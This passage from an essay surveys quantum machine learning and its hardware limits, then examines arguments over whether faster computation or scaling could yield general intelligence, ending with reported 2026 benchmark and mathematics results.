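Another approach is to build a new kind of model, called a quantum neural network, from a circuit of quantum operations with adjustable settings. A classical computer changes the settings to improve the circuit's measured output, much as it would train an ordinary network.

These models are hard to train because of barren plateaus, regions where changing the settings has almost no effect on the output. In many designs, the effect shrinks exponentially with the number of qubits. If it halved with each additional qubit, at 50 qubits it would be about 10⁻¹⁵ of its original size. Measurement results are random, and averaging *k* of them reduces the error only by a factor of √*k*, so detecting such a small effect would take around 10³⁰ runs for each adjustment.

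Researchers have found designs without barren plateaus, but those designs may not need a quantum computer. Cerezo, Larocca and colleagues (2023) examined many of the common ones in *Does provable absence of barren plateaus imply classical simulability?* and found that a classical computer can often simulate them efficiently, sometimes after a quantum computer has collected some initial data. The designs avoid barren plateaus by using only a small part of the space of possible quantum states, and a classical computer can keep track of that part. The evidence comes from individual cases, so it does not rule out a model that is both easy to train and hard to simulate.

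Quantum models have also done poorly in direct comparisons with classical ones. In *Better than classical?*, Bowles, Ahmed and Schuld (2024) tested 12 popular quantum models on sorting items into two groups, using 160 small datasets. Standard classical models did better overall. Removing entanglement, the quantum correlation between qubits, often left the quantum models equally or more accurate. The tests were small enough to simulate on ordinary computers, so they are weak evidence about what larger quantum models could do.

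### The strongest positive results

A Google team has since found quantum models that are both easy to train and hard to simulate. *Generative quantum advantage for classical and quantum problems* (Huang, Broughton and colleagues, 2025) describes models that generate strings of bits with particular probabilities. The team proved that a classical computer can efficiently learn the models' settings from examples. Under standard assumptions, however, only a quantum computer can efficiently generate new strings from the trained model.

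Researchers ran quantum models on a Google chip with up to 68 qubits. Ordinary transformers trained on the same examples did worse as the problems grew. The version the researchers trained and ran was still within reach of classical computers. To make the case for a larger one, they showed mathematically that an earlier 67-qubit Google experiment was equivalent to running such a model. They estimated that the quantum model would do better than a leading supercomputer, even if the supercomputer ran for 18,000 years.

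The examples came from a quantum model of the same kind, with settings that the team had chosen in advance. The result therefore proves that only quantum computers can reproduce some learnable patterns, but it doesn't show that text, images or other useful data contain such patterns. Huang and colleagues list the search for practical data as future work.

Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (2026), in *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data*, found a quantum advantage in memory, not speed, on ordinary data. Their quantum computer uses one example at a time to rotate its qubits slightly, then discards the example. After enough examples, the rotations add up to an operation that represents the whole dataset. The computer can then solve the learning problem and produce a compact classical model that makes predictions.

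They proved that this works for sorting items into two groups and for summarizing data with many features. A classical computer that sees the same number of examples would need exponentially more memory. The proof assumes only that quantum mechanics is correct, so no classical algorithm can overturn it the way Tang's overturned the quantum advantage for recommendations.

Zhao and colleagues also estimated the savings on real data, including film reviews and measurements of gene activity in single cells. They predicted the quantum computer's performance with classical calculations rather than running the algorithm on a quantum machine. Fewer than 60 error-corrected qubits would replace between ten thousand and a million times as many stored numbers. The advantage has little practical value at these sizes, because a million times 60 is only 60 million numbers, which a phone can hold, and a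 classical computer with enough memory may well be faster.

The method would be more useful for data too large to store, such as the output of a particle collider. Tomašev and colleagues imagine attaching a module of fewer than 300 error-corrected qubits to a language model to record everything that ever passes through the model. Users could ask only certain kinds of question about the record, and only a limited number of times. The tasks covered by the proof are also much simpler than language modelling. The classifier, for example, draws a single flat boundary between two groups.

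The largest proven advantages arise when the data itself is quantum. If a sensor passes a quantum state directly to a quantum computer, the computer can process it, or compare it with other stored states, before measuring anything. For some tasks this takes exponentially fewer samples than measuring each state as it arrives, and no amount of classical computation can make up the difference. Researchers have demonstrated this in experiments, but Tomašev and colleagues say its use on real problems remains unclear, and the technology for moving quantum states from sensors to computers needs improvement.

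They expect the first practical benefit to come from quantum computers that produce training data for classical AI. Chemists already use AI to predict the properties of molecules and materials, but accurate data is scarce where quantum effects are strong, because those cases are hard to calculate and measure. A quantum computer could simulate them. *Quantum-classical crossover in fault-tolerant quantum dynamics simulation* (2026) estimates that simulating a chain of 100 interacting quantum particles would take about 2 hours on an error-corrected quantum computer and about 100 years with one of the leading classical methods. Training on data from such simulations could make specialized scientific models more accurate. A general-purpose model could use a quantum computer too, but as an outside tool, much as it now uses a calculator.

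### How close are useful machines?

*We're a Step Closer to Quantum Computers* (Nield, October 2026) described today's quantum computers as relatively small and limited prototypes. The main obstacle is errors. Published estimates often assume that a physical qubit fails about once in a thousand operations, which would ruin any long calculation. Error correction spreads the information in one logical qubit over many physical qubits, so the computer can detect and repair errors as it runs. Hoefler and colleagues calculate that each logical qubit takes about 1,900 physical qubits. Their machine with 10,000 logical qubits would therefore need about 19 million physical qubits, and the simulation of 100 particles would need about 370,000.

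*Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) estimates how many operations different uses of quantum computers require. The first practical advantages, in specialized simulations, might take between a million and a billion. Chemistry, codebreaking and optimization would take between a billion and a trillion. Even the simplest quadratic speed-up in Babbush and colleagues' table needs about 50 million operations to break even with one processor core, and about 50 billion to break even with a thousand cores.

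Several companies reported progress in 2026. Atom Computing ran repeated rounds of error correction on a machine made of individual atoms, and its logical error rate fell as it used more physical qubits (Tech Times, *Atom Computing Runs First Multi-Round Error Correction on Neutral-Atom Quantum Chip*, 2026). Scaling up depends on this drop, because adding qubits to poor enough hardware only adds errors. In November, Quantinuum reported a record-low failure rate of 0.0005% on its Helios processor (Hughes, *A new record in quantum error correction*, 2026). That is one failure in 200,000, but a calculation with a billion operations needs a failure rate below about one in a billion to have a good chance of finishing correctly.

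The number of logical qubits alone is a poor guide to what a machine can do. For example, *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Infleqtion ran 30 logical qubits on 80 atoms, but with a code that can detect errors and not correct them. When such a code finds an error, the usual remedy is to discard the run and start again. This works for short calculations, but in a long one almost every run would contain an error. In September, Microsoft and Qolab proposed four conditions for calling a logical qubit scalable, and *Scalable Logical Qubits* (Ivezic, 2026) applies them to ten studies.

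In October, Google reported an advance with magic states, which are specially prepared qubits that the computer uses up in its most resource-intensive logic operations (Starr, 2026, *Google's Quantum Computer Just Achieved a Major Breakthrough With 'Magic States'*). Preparing them accounts for most of the 170 microseconds in Babbush and colleagues' estimate, so faster production would shorten break-even times.

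In July, IBM and the University of Chicago announced a calculation on logical qubits that they said was beyond the leading classical simulation methods and gave trustworthy results (IBM, 2026). Claims like this are sometimes premature. *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* describes an earlier quantum simulation of a magnetic material that beat brute-force classical methods. Other researchers later reproduced its results with classical programs that made better use of the problem's structure.

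At present, AI is helping quantum computing more than the reverse. Quantum error correction depends on a classical program called a decoder, which must identify errors from a stream of measurements before more build up. Google DeepMind's AlphaQubit 2, a neural network, does this in less than a microsecond per round of measurements. It also works with error-correcting codes that had been difficult to decode, which gives engineers more designs to choose from.

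## Can accelerating existing algorithms produce general intelligence?

In 1955, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College on how to make machines simulate intelligence. The name "artificial intelligence" comes from their proposal. They allowed that existing computers might be too slow, and have too little memory, to match the human brain, but they thought the major obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have".

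Both obstacles turned out to be large. IBM's 704, a leading scientific computer of the time, could do about 12,000 floating-point additions a second. The fastest run in the NanoGPT speedrun takes roughly 2.7 × 10¹⁷ operations, assuming its chips run at 40% of peak speed. Training even a small language model with one of the most compute-efficient methods we know would therefore have taken a 704 about 700,000 years.

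Grabowska and Gunia (2024), in *On quantum computing for artificial superintelligence*, defend a view close to the Dartmouth one. They ask whether quantum computers could lead to superintelligence, which Nick Bostrom defines as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. They treat general reasoning in an uncertain environment as the core of general intelligence, and doubt that faster computation would produce it. Their argument has roughly these steps:

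1. Quantum computers might lead to superintelligence by crossing the limits of computability, by accelerating existing AI algorithms, or by reproducing quantum processes on which the mind depends.
2. They cannot solve problems that are unsolvable for ordinary computers, and probably cannot solve the hardest NP problems efficiently.
3. Existing AI systems are specialized, and accelerating a specialized system does not make it general.
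4. Reinforcement learning, the most promising route to general reasoning, is limited by how often the learner can interact with its environment.
5. Bayesian inference, the other main candidate, is intractable for quantum computers too.
6. Nobody has shown that general reasoning is computable, and the "no free lunch" theorems rule out an algorithm that does well on every kind of problem.
7. There is no good evidence that the mind depends on quantum effects.
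8. So there is no good reason to expect quantum computers to produce superintelligence.

Grabowska and Gunia conclude in their introduction that quantum computers cannot contribute to artificial superintelligence, but in their abstract they claim only that the evidence is insufficient. The steps above support the weaker claim at most. They could show that faster computers need not produce general intelligence, but a lack of evidence that quantum computers will contribute to superintelligence doesn't prove that they can't.

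### Computability and quantum minds

The second step is mostly sound, for the reasons given in the previous section. Grabowska and Gunia add that physics limits every computer. For instance, Bremermann's limit caps how fast a given mass can process information.

These limits do not show that superintelligence is out of reach. The argument that it is assumes that a quantum-driven intelligence explosion would have to overcome two barriers, unsolvable problems and problems that take exponential time. People are intelligent even though they can overcome neither. A machine could be far better than any human at science or strategy without solving any uncomputable problems. Current hardware is also far from Bremermann's limit, which allows about 10⁵⁰ bits per second per kilogram, while an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second.

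The physicist Roger Penrose is a major source of the idea that the mind depends on quantum effects. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Penrose argued that human mathematicians can see that such a statement is true, so no program following fixed rules can fully reproduce their understanding. The usual reply is that mathematicians can see this only if they know the axioms are consistent, and nobody knows whether the rules behind human reasoning, if there are any, are consistent.

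With the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff, Penrose proposed that consciousness arises from uncomputable quantum processes in microtubules, tiny tubes inside neurons. The main objection is that the brain is too warm and wet for delicate quantum states to last. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that they would last about 10⁻¹³ seconds in a microtubule, while a neuron takes about 10⁻³ seconds to fire. Hameroff and colleagues replied with an estimate of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, which is still shorter than the firing time. Grabowska and Gunia also point out that people are bad at tasks such as factoring, which quantum computers should excel at.

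If Penrose is right, an ordinary quantum computer would not be enough. His theory requires processes that no program can simulate, and a classical program can simulate any quantum computer given enough time and memory.

### Would faster specialized systems become general?

The main argument that accelerating existing algorithms won't produce general intelligence is that those algorithms are specialized. Grabowska and Gunia imagine engineers writing millions of programs for millions of situations, an approach the writer Piero Scaruffi calls brute-force AI. They say such a collection could be very useful but could not reason about a situation that nobody had foreseen.

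This is true of a chess program, which still plays only chess when it runs a thousand times faster, but it fits language models poorly. They learn to translate, write code and answer science questions from the same training on text, without anyone writing a program for each task. Grabowska and Gunia classify natural language processing as a narrow technique, along with expert systems, which follow hand-written rules.

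Their argument is also much stronger against acceleration than against scaling. Running an algorithm faster gives the same result sooner, so almost by definition, acceleration alone cannot make a system general. Scaling, however, produces a different system. GPT-3 had nearly the same design as GPT-2, but OpenAI used roughly 350 times as much compute to train it. GPT-3 could pick up many new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, which GPT-2 could hardly do. Grabowska and Gunia come close to discussing scaling when they question whether "mere intensification of one already known computing strategy" would be enough. Their case against scaling has to rest on the limits they see in particular methods.

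The first of these is the need for interaction. Researchers have found quadratic quantum speed-ups for the step in which a reinforcement learning system chooses its action, but the system must then wait for its environment to respond. If waiting takes 90% of the time, making every decision instantly would speed up learning by only about 11%.

That limit is serious for a robot learning to fold clothes, but it disappears when the environment is itself a program, because a faster computer then speeds up both the learner and the environment. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games of Go against itself in its first three days of training. At an hour per game, a person playing nonstop would need about 560 years. Programming and formal mathematics work in much the same way, since a computer can run the code or check the proof. Whether acceleration helps a system learn therefore depends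 on what it is learning, so Grabowska and Gunia's premise is true of only some skills.

Bayesian inference calculates how likely something is from prior beliefs and evidence. An exact calculation may require adding up the probabilities of every combination of values for the unknown variables. With 50 true-or-false variables, there are about 10¹⁵ combinations, and each additional variable doubles the number. Exact inference is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem whose solutions can be checked quickly.

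*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes training a neural network to estimate the total instead. The estimates approach the correct probabilities as computing power grows, but this guarantee applies only in the limit. Even a good approximation is intractable in the worst case, so the method would work only on problems with some structure for the network to learn. Human reasoning has to rely on structure too, and Grabowska and Gunia themselves observe that people look for satisfactory solutions rather than optimal ones. If people reason well enough without exact Bayesian inference, a machine wouldn't need it to reason as well as they do.

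David Wolpert and William Macready's "no free lunch" theorems from the 1990s are easy to misread in a similar way. Suppose a program has seen the answers to three yes-or-no questions and must predict the fourth. Of all the possible patterns that fit the first three answers, half have "yes" as the fourth answer and half have "no", so averaged over all of them, no method of prediction does better than a coin toss. But the theorems assume that every pattern is equally likely, which isn't true in the real world. People can learn even though the theorems apply to them as much as to machines.

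*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) proves that the lowest average score a system can be given, by changing how much each task counts, equals its score on its worst task. If a model scores 95% on programming and 20% on counting objects in pictures, a critic can bring its average down to 20% by testing only counting, while an admirer can raise it to 95% by testing only programming. Nobody can therefore call a system generally intelligent without specifying which tasks count and how much. Much of the disagreement about present systems comes from different choices of tasks and weights.

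Grabowska and Gunia are right that general reasoning has not been proven to be computable, but no one has identified a human ability that is uncomputable.

### Is human-like thinking too hard to learn?

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved something stronger. They accept that thinking is a form of computation but argue that learning to reproduce it from data would take an astronomical amount of time or data. If so, neither faster chips nor better learning algorithms would help much.

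They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect records of how people behave in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. Ingenia must find a program, below some maximum length, that gives human-like responses slightly more often than chance. The margin can shrink as situations become more complicated, as long as it stays above 1/*n*^*d*, where *n* is the length of the situation's description and *d* is a fixed number. The method doesn't have to find such a program every time.

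The proof connects Ingenia's task to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver gets example inputs, each labelled 0 or 1, and a guarantee that either a small, fast program predicts every label correctly or no small program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver must determine which is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable if NP-hard problems have no efficient solution, as nearly all computer scientists assume.

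Suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method. We could run it on the examples several times, test the resulting programs on new examples and keep the best one. If it beat chance, a perfect program would have to exist; otherwise, we could conclude that none did. That would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, so the fast learning method cannot exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI systems built in the next few decades will be "decoys", which seem human-like only until someone tests them properly.

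Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds that the claim is about examples of human behaviour, but the proof requires a method that works on examples from any source that a computer can sample efficiently. The proof shows that no fast method can learn from all such sources, which was already well known, but it does not show that human behaviour is one of the hard ones. The same reasoning would "prove" that a computer cannot learn to tell whether an image is brighter or darker than average grey, because the proof does not depend on what the examples are about.

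One could repair the argument by claiming that human behaviour does contain the hard cases. With pen and paper, people can follow almost any procedure, including ones that scramble a message so that nobody can work backwards from the result. Guerzhoy replies that people have limited working memory and usually write down their intermediate steps, which makes the procedure much easier to learn. If the steps are missing from the data, the task may be impossible, but it isn't very interesting, because a system isn't unintelligent just for failing to predict a message encrypted with a secret key it has never seen.

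Any real learning method also has an inductive bias, a tendency to favour some patterns over others. Convolutional networks, for example, are built to detect patterns among nearby pixels, which makes learning from photographs much easier. A bias that suits human behaviour might make Ingenia's task feasible, though Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that such a bias exists.

Van Rooij and colleagues also say that existing systems fail to meet the low standard in their theorem. This looks false, at least for written language. In the earlier example, a 10-billion-parameter model gave the next token a typical probability of about 12%, while a random guess among 50,000 tokens would be right 0.002% of the time. No finite test can refute the theorem itself, because it concerns what happens as situations grow without limit, but the claim about existing systems is empirical.

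Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds an argument from evolution. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures that use language. If producing such creatures were intractable, either an exponentially unlikely event happened here, or P equals NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. The argument counts against the broader claim in van Rooij and colleagues' abstract that creating human-level cognition is inherently intractable. It doesn't settle whether Ingenia's task is possible, because evolution did not learn from records of human behaviour.

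### Hard problems in practice

A looser argument from complexity is that most useful problems become so much harder as they grow that even a very powerful AI would do only slightly better than people. In an example from the writer Ramez Naam, the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as its designers could then build one only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as those designers. That is about 70% of the AI's own level, so each new generation would be less intelligent than the last.

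Gwern's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* points out that the AI could copy itself, which would give a successor 100% as intelligent with almost no effort. It could also get more computing power, which Naam's calculation holds fixed. More generally, the essay objects that complexity theory usually describes how hard it is to solve the worst cases exactly. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, is NP-hard. Yet programs have found the exact solution for 85,900 cities, and a route through 1,904,711 cities that is at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible.

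Small advantages can also have large effects. Based on chess ratings in 2016, the program Komodo should have scored about 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his best. If that were its chance of winning each game, Komodo would win about 99.8% of five-game matches.

These objections show that complexity theory does not prevent AI from becoming powerful, but not that speed would make it powerful. If each additional element doubles the work, a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only ten more elements. Most of the ways around this limit that Gwern lists are changes of method, such as accepting an approximate answer or exploiting the structure of the cases that come up in practice. On this point, the essay partly supports Grabowska and Gunia.

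The June 2026 blog post *Respect the P v NP Problem*, from Computational Complexity, observes that AI has brought many of the practical benefits people expected if P equalled NP, while encryption has stayed secure. The claim about encryption needed qualifying in July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures. Experts had studied HAWK for two years without finding the attack.

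### Skill and intelligence

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) gives a different reason to doubt that computation is enough. Chollet, an AI researcher, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. The measure rises with the difficulty of the tasks the system masters and falls with the knowledge built into it and the experience it needs. If one system learns a new game well in 20 rounds and another needs two million, the first is more intelligent, even if they end up playing equally well. A developer with unlimited training data can train a system to almost any level of skill without making it more intelligent in this sense.

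By this definition, a faster chip that gets a system through its two million rounds sooner doesn't make the system more intelligent, because Chollet's measure counts experience and not computation. But a system that uses extra computation to learn more from each round does become more intelligent.

Chollet designed a series of tests called ARC to measure this ability with puzzles that are easy for most people and unlike anything in the training data. More compute improved scores somewhat on the first version. According to ARC Prize, which runs the tests, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% in December 2024, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute.

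### The case for more computation

The best-known argument on the other side is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. Sutton argues that general methods that exploit growing computing power have repeatedly beaten methods built on human expertise. In chess, programs that searched huge numbers of moves beat programs that encoded what grandmasters knew. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems based on linguists' knowledge of words and sounds. Sutton identifies search and learning as the two kinds of method that keep improving with more computation.

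Developers need more than bigger computers, although Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" is often read as saying otherwise. Someone had to invent the methods that could use the extra computation, and many other methods gained little from it. An LSTM, for example, improves much more slowly than a transformer as compute grows. Sutton does not treat language models as proof of the essay's lesson. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that they imitate people and do not learn from the consequences of their own actions.

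Marcus Hutter's AIXI (2000), a mathematical description of an ideal learner, shows how far computation could go in principle. AIXI considers every program that could have produced its observations so far and gives a program of *ℓ* bits a weight of 2^(−*ℓ*), so simpler explanations count for more. A 10-bit program gets a weight of about one in a thousand, and a 20-bit program about one in a million. AIXI then chooses the action with the highest expected reward under these weights. Hutter proved that no other strategy does better on average under the same weights. The method fits in one equation and needs no separate theory of language, vision or planning.

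AIXI is uncomputable, but Hutter also described a version that considers only programs up to length *l* and running time *t*. It needs about *t* × 2^*l* steps for each decision. If *l* is 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of plain text, that is more than 10³⁰¹ steps. A quadratic quantum speed-up would reduce this to about 10¹⁵⁰. A computer with the mass of the Earth, working at Bremermann's limit for the age of the universe, could process only about 10⁹² bits.

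So if we accept Hutter's definition of intelligence, an existing algorithm would in principle become generally intelligent if it ran fast enough, but the required speed is physically impossible. The guarantee of intelligence also depends on the language used to write the programs, because the language determines which explanations count as simple. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a bad choice of language can make AIXI behave very badly.

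Evolution is a less extreme example, since it did produce general intelligence. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated what it would cost to repeat the process on a computer in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). They assumed about 10²⁵ neurons alive at any time, most of them in insects and other small animals, and a billion years of evolution. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations for each second of activity. To fit a billion years into one year, a computer would therefore need

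10²⁵ × 10³ × 10⁹ = 10³⁷ FLOP/s.

The estimates range from 10³¹ FLOP/s with simpler models to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s with more detailed ones. Even the low end is about 670 million times the combined peak of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025, which is about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP/s. If the supply kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it would reach the low end in about 17 years and the high end in about 42, but nobody has a plausible account of how to pay for or power that much growth. The estimates also leave out the animals' bodies and surroundings.

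Shulman and Bostrom point out that engineers could probably do much better than evolution, which wasn't directed at intelligence and mostly selected for other traits. But intelligence may have evolved only by luck. Even if it evolved on only one planet in 10³⁰, observers on that planet would still find that it had evolved there. If it is that rare, a single replay of evolution would almost certainly fail to produce it, and Guerzhoy's "exponentially unlikely event" would be less strange than it seems. Octopuses and crows are some evidence that intelligence isn't so rare, because they evolved considerable intelligence separately from humans, but they aren't evidence about the last step to human abilities, which happened once.

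Language models have needed far less computation. GPT-6 Astra's training run, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, used roughly 300 billion times less than a year of computing at the low end of Shulman and Bostrom's range. The difference comes largely from training on text written by people, who already had the results of evolution and thousands of years of culture. This reduction does not depend on faster chips, though developers needed fast chips to make use of it.

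### The record in 2026

The ARC tests have since become one of the clearest records of how quickly AI systems are improving at unfamiliar tasks. In ARC-AGI-3, a system plays small games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

| Test | Earlier result | Result in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (o3, May 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
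| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | under 1% (best models, March 2026) | 70.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra), 79% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| ARC-AGI-3, setup adapted for OpenAI's models | none | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

The earlier results come from Chollet and colleagues' *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) and the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Mowshowitz reports the November results in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (both 2026).

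Faster chips cannot explain the rise directly, because the score counts actions, not time. Larger pre-training runs probably explain little of it. The largest known training run less than doubled between July 2025 and September 2026, and at 10 ECI points per tenfold increase, a doubling adds about three points. Changing only the setup around GPT-6.2 Astra changed its score by almost 30 percentage points.

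Much of the rest probably came from letting models reason for longer and from reinforcement learning on reasoning, in which they practise on problems with checkable answers. No developer has published a breakdown, and compute for post-training may have grown a great deal. Companies may also have trained their models on similar games. If they did, part of the gain would count as experience rather than intelligence under Chollet's definition, though the games in the test could still be new to the model.

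It is debatable whether reinforcement learning on reasoning counts as an existing algorithm. Its basic method for turning rewards into changes in a network's parameters dates from 1992, and transformers date from 2017. Grabowska and Gunia called reinforcement learning one of the most promising approaches. On this view, developers got these results by combining known algorithms and running them at a large scale, which achieved more than Grabowska and Gunia expected. But the combination could also count as a new idea, which developers needed in addition to faster computers. Either way, accelerating a model from 2020 would not have been enough. GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, so it could not have used more than a few pages of its own reasoning, however fast it ran.

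AI systems have also solved major open problems in mathematics. After the Navier–Stokes result in September, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof in October that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of another Millennium Prize problem. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed.

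These proofs are hard to reconcile with the view that AI systems are only specialized tools that cannot reason about anything new. They also undermine any argument that human mathematical achievement is evidence of something uncomputable. But they depended on more than running a program for longer. Douglas, Gross and colleagues, reporting for the outside committee that accepted one of the proofs, wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that the proof did not properly credit the earlier human work it rests on.

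Mathematics also suits this kind of progress unusually well, because a computer can check every step. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, but they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly.

*Why Code, Why Now* (2026) explains the difference in terms of information. It ranks learning problems in five levels by the quality of their feedback, from none to immediate and certain, as when a program passes or fails its tests. If the feedback doesn't contain the information a learner needs, a larger model or more computation can't make up for it. But imperfect feedback can be enough for some purposes. The paper draws on a result by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, who proved that a learner shown only valid sentences from an unknown language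 can eventually produce new valid ones, even if it can never identify the language.

Sometimes the information is available but developers lack a method for learning from it. The forum post *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* gives video as an example. Despite years of research, AI models cannot learn from video nearly as well as they learn from text, and the post argues that a shortage of compute or data is not the reason. Poor scores on visual questions in *Humanity's First Exam* confirm the weakness, but the post's explanation is less certain. A minute of video contains far more raw data than a transcript of a minute of speech, so learning from video may need both a better method and much more computation.

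Despite the gap between verifiable and open-ended tasks, Kinniment and colleagues found in METR's November study that models were also getting better at tasks that are hard to score. The difficulty of scoring these tasks makes them harder to train on, and it also makes estimates of how far AI lags behind on them less reliable than its scores in mathematics or programming.
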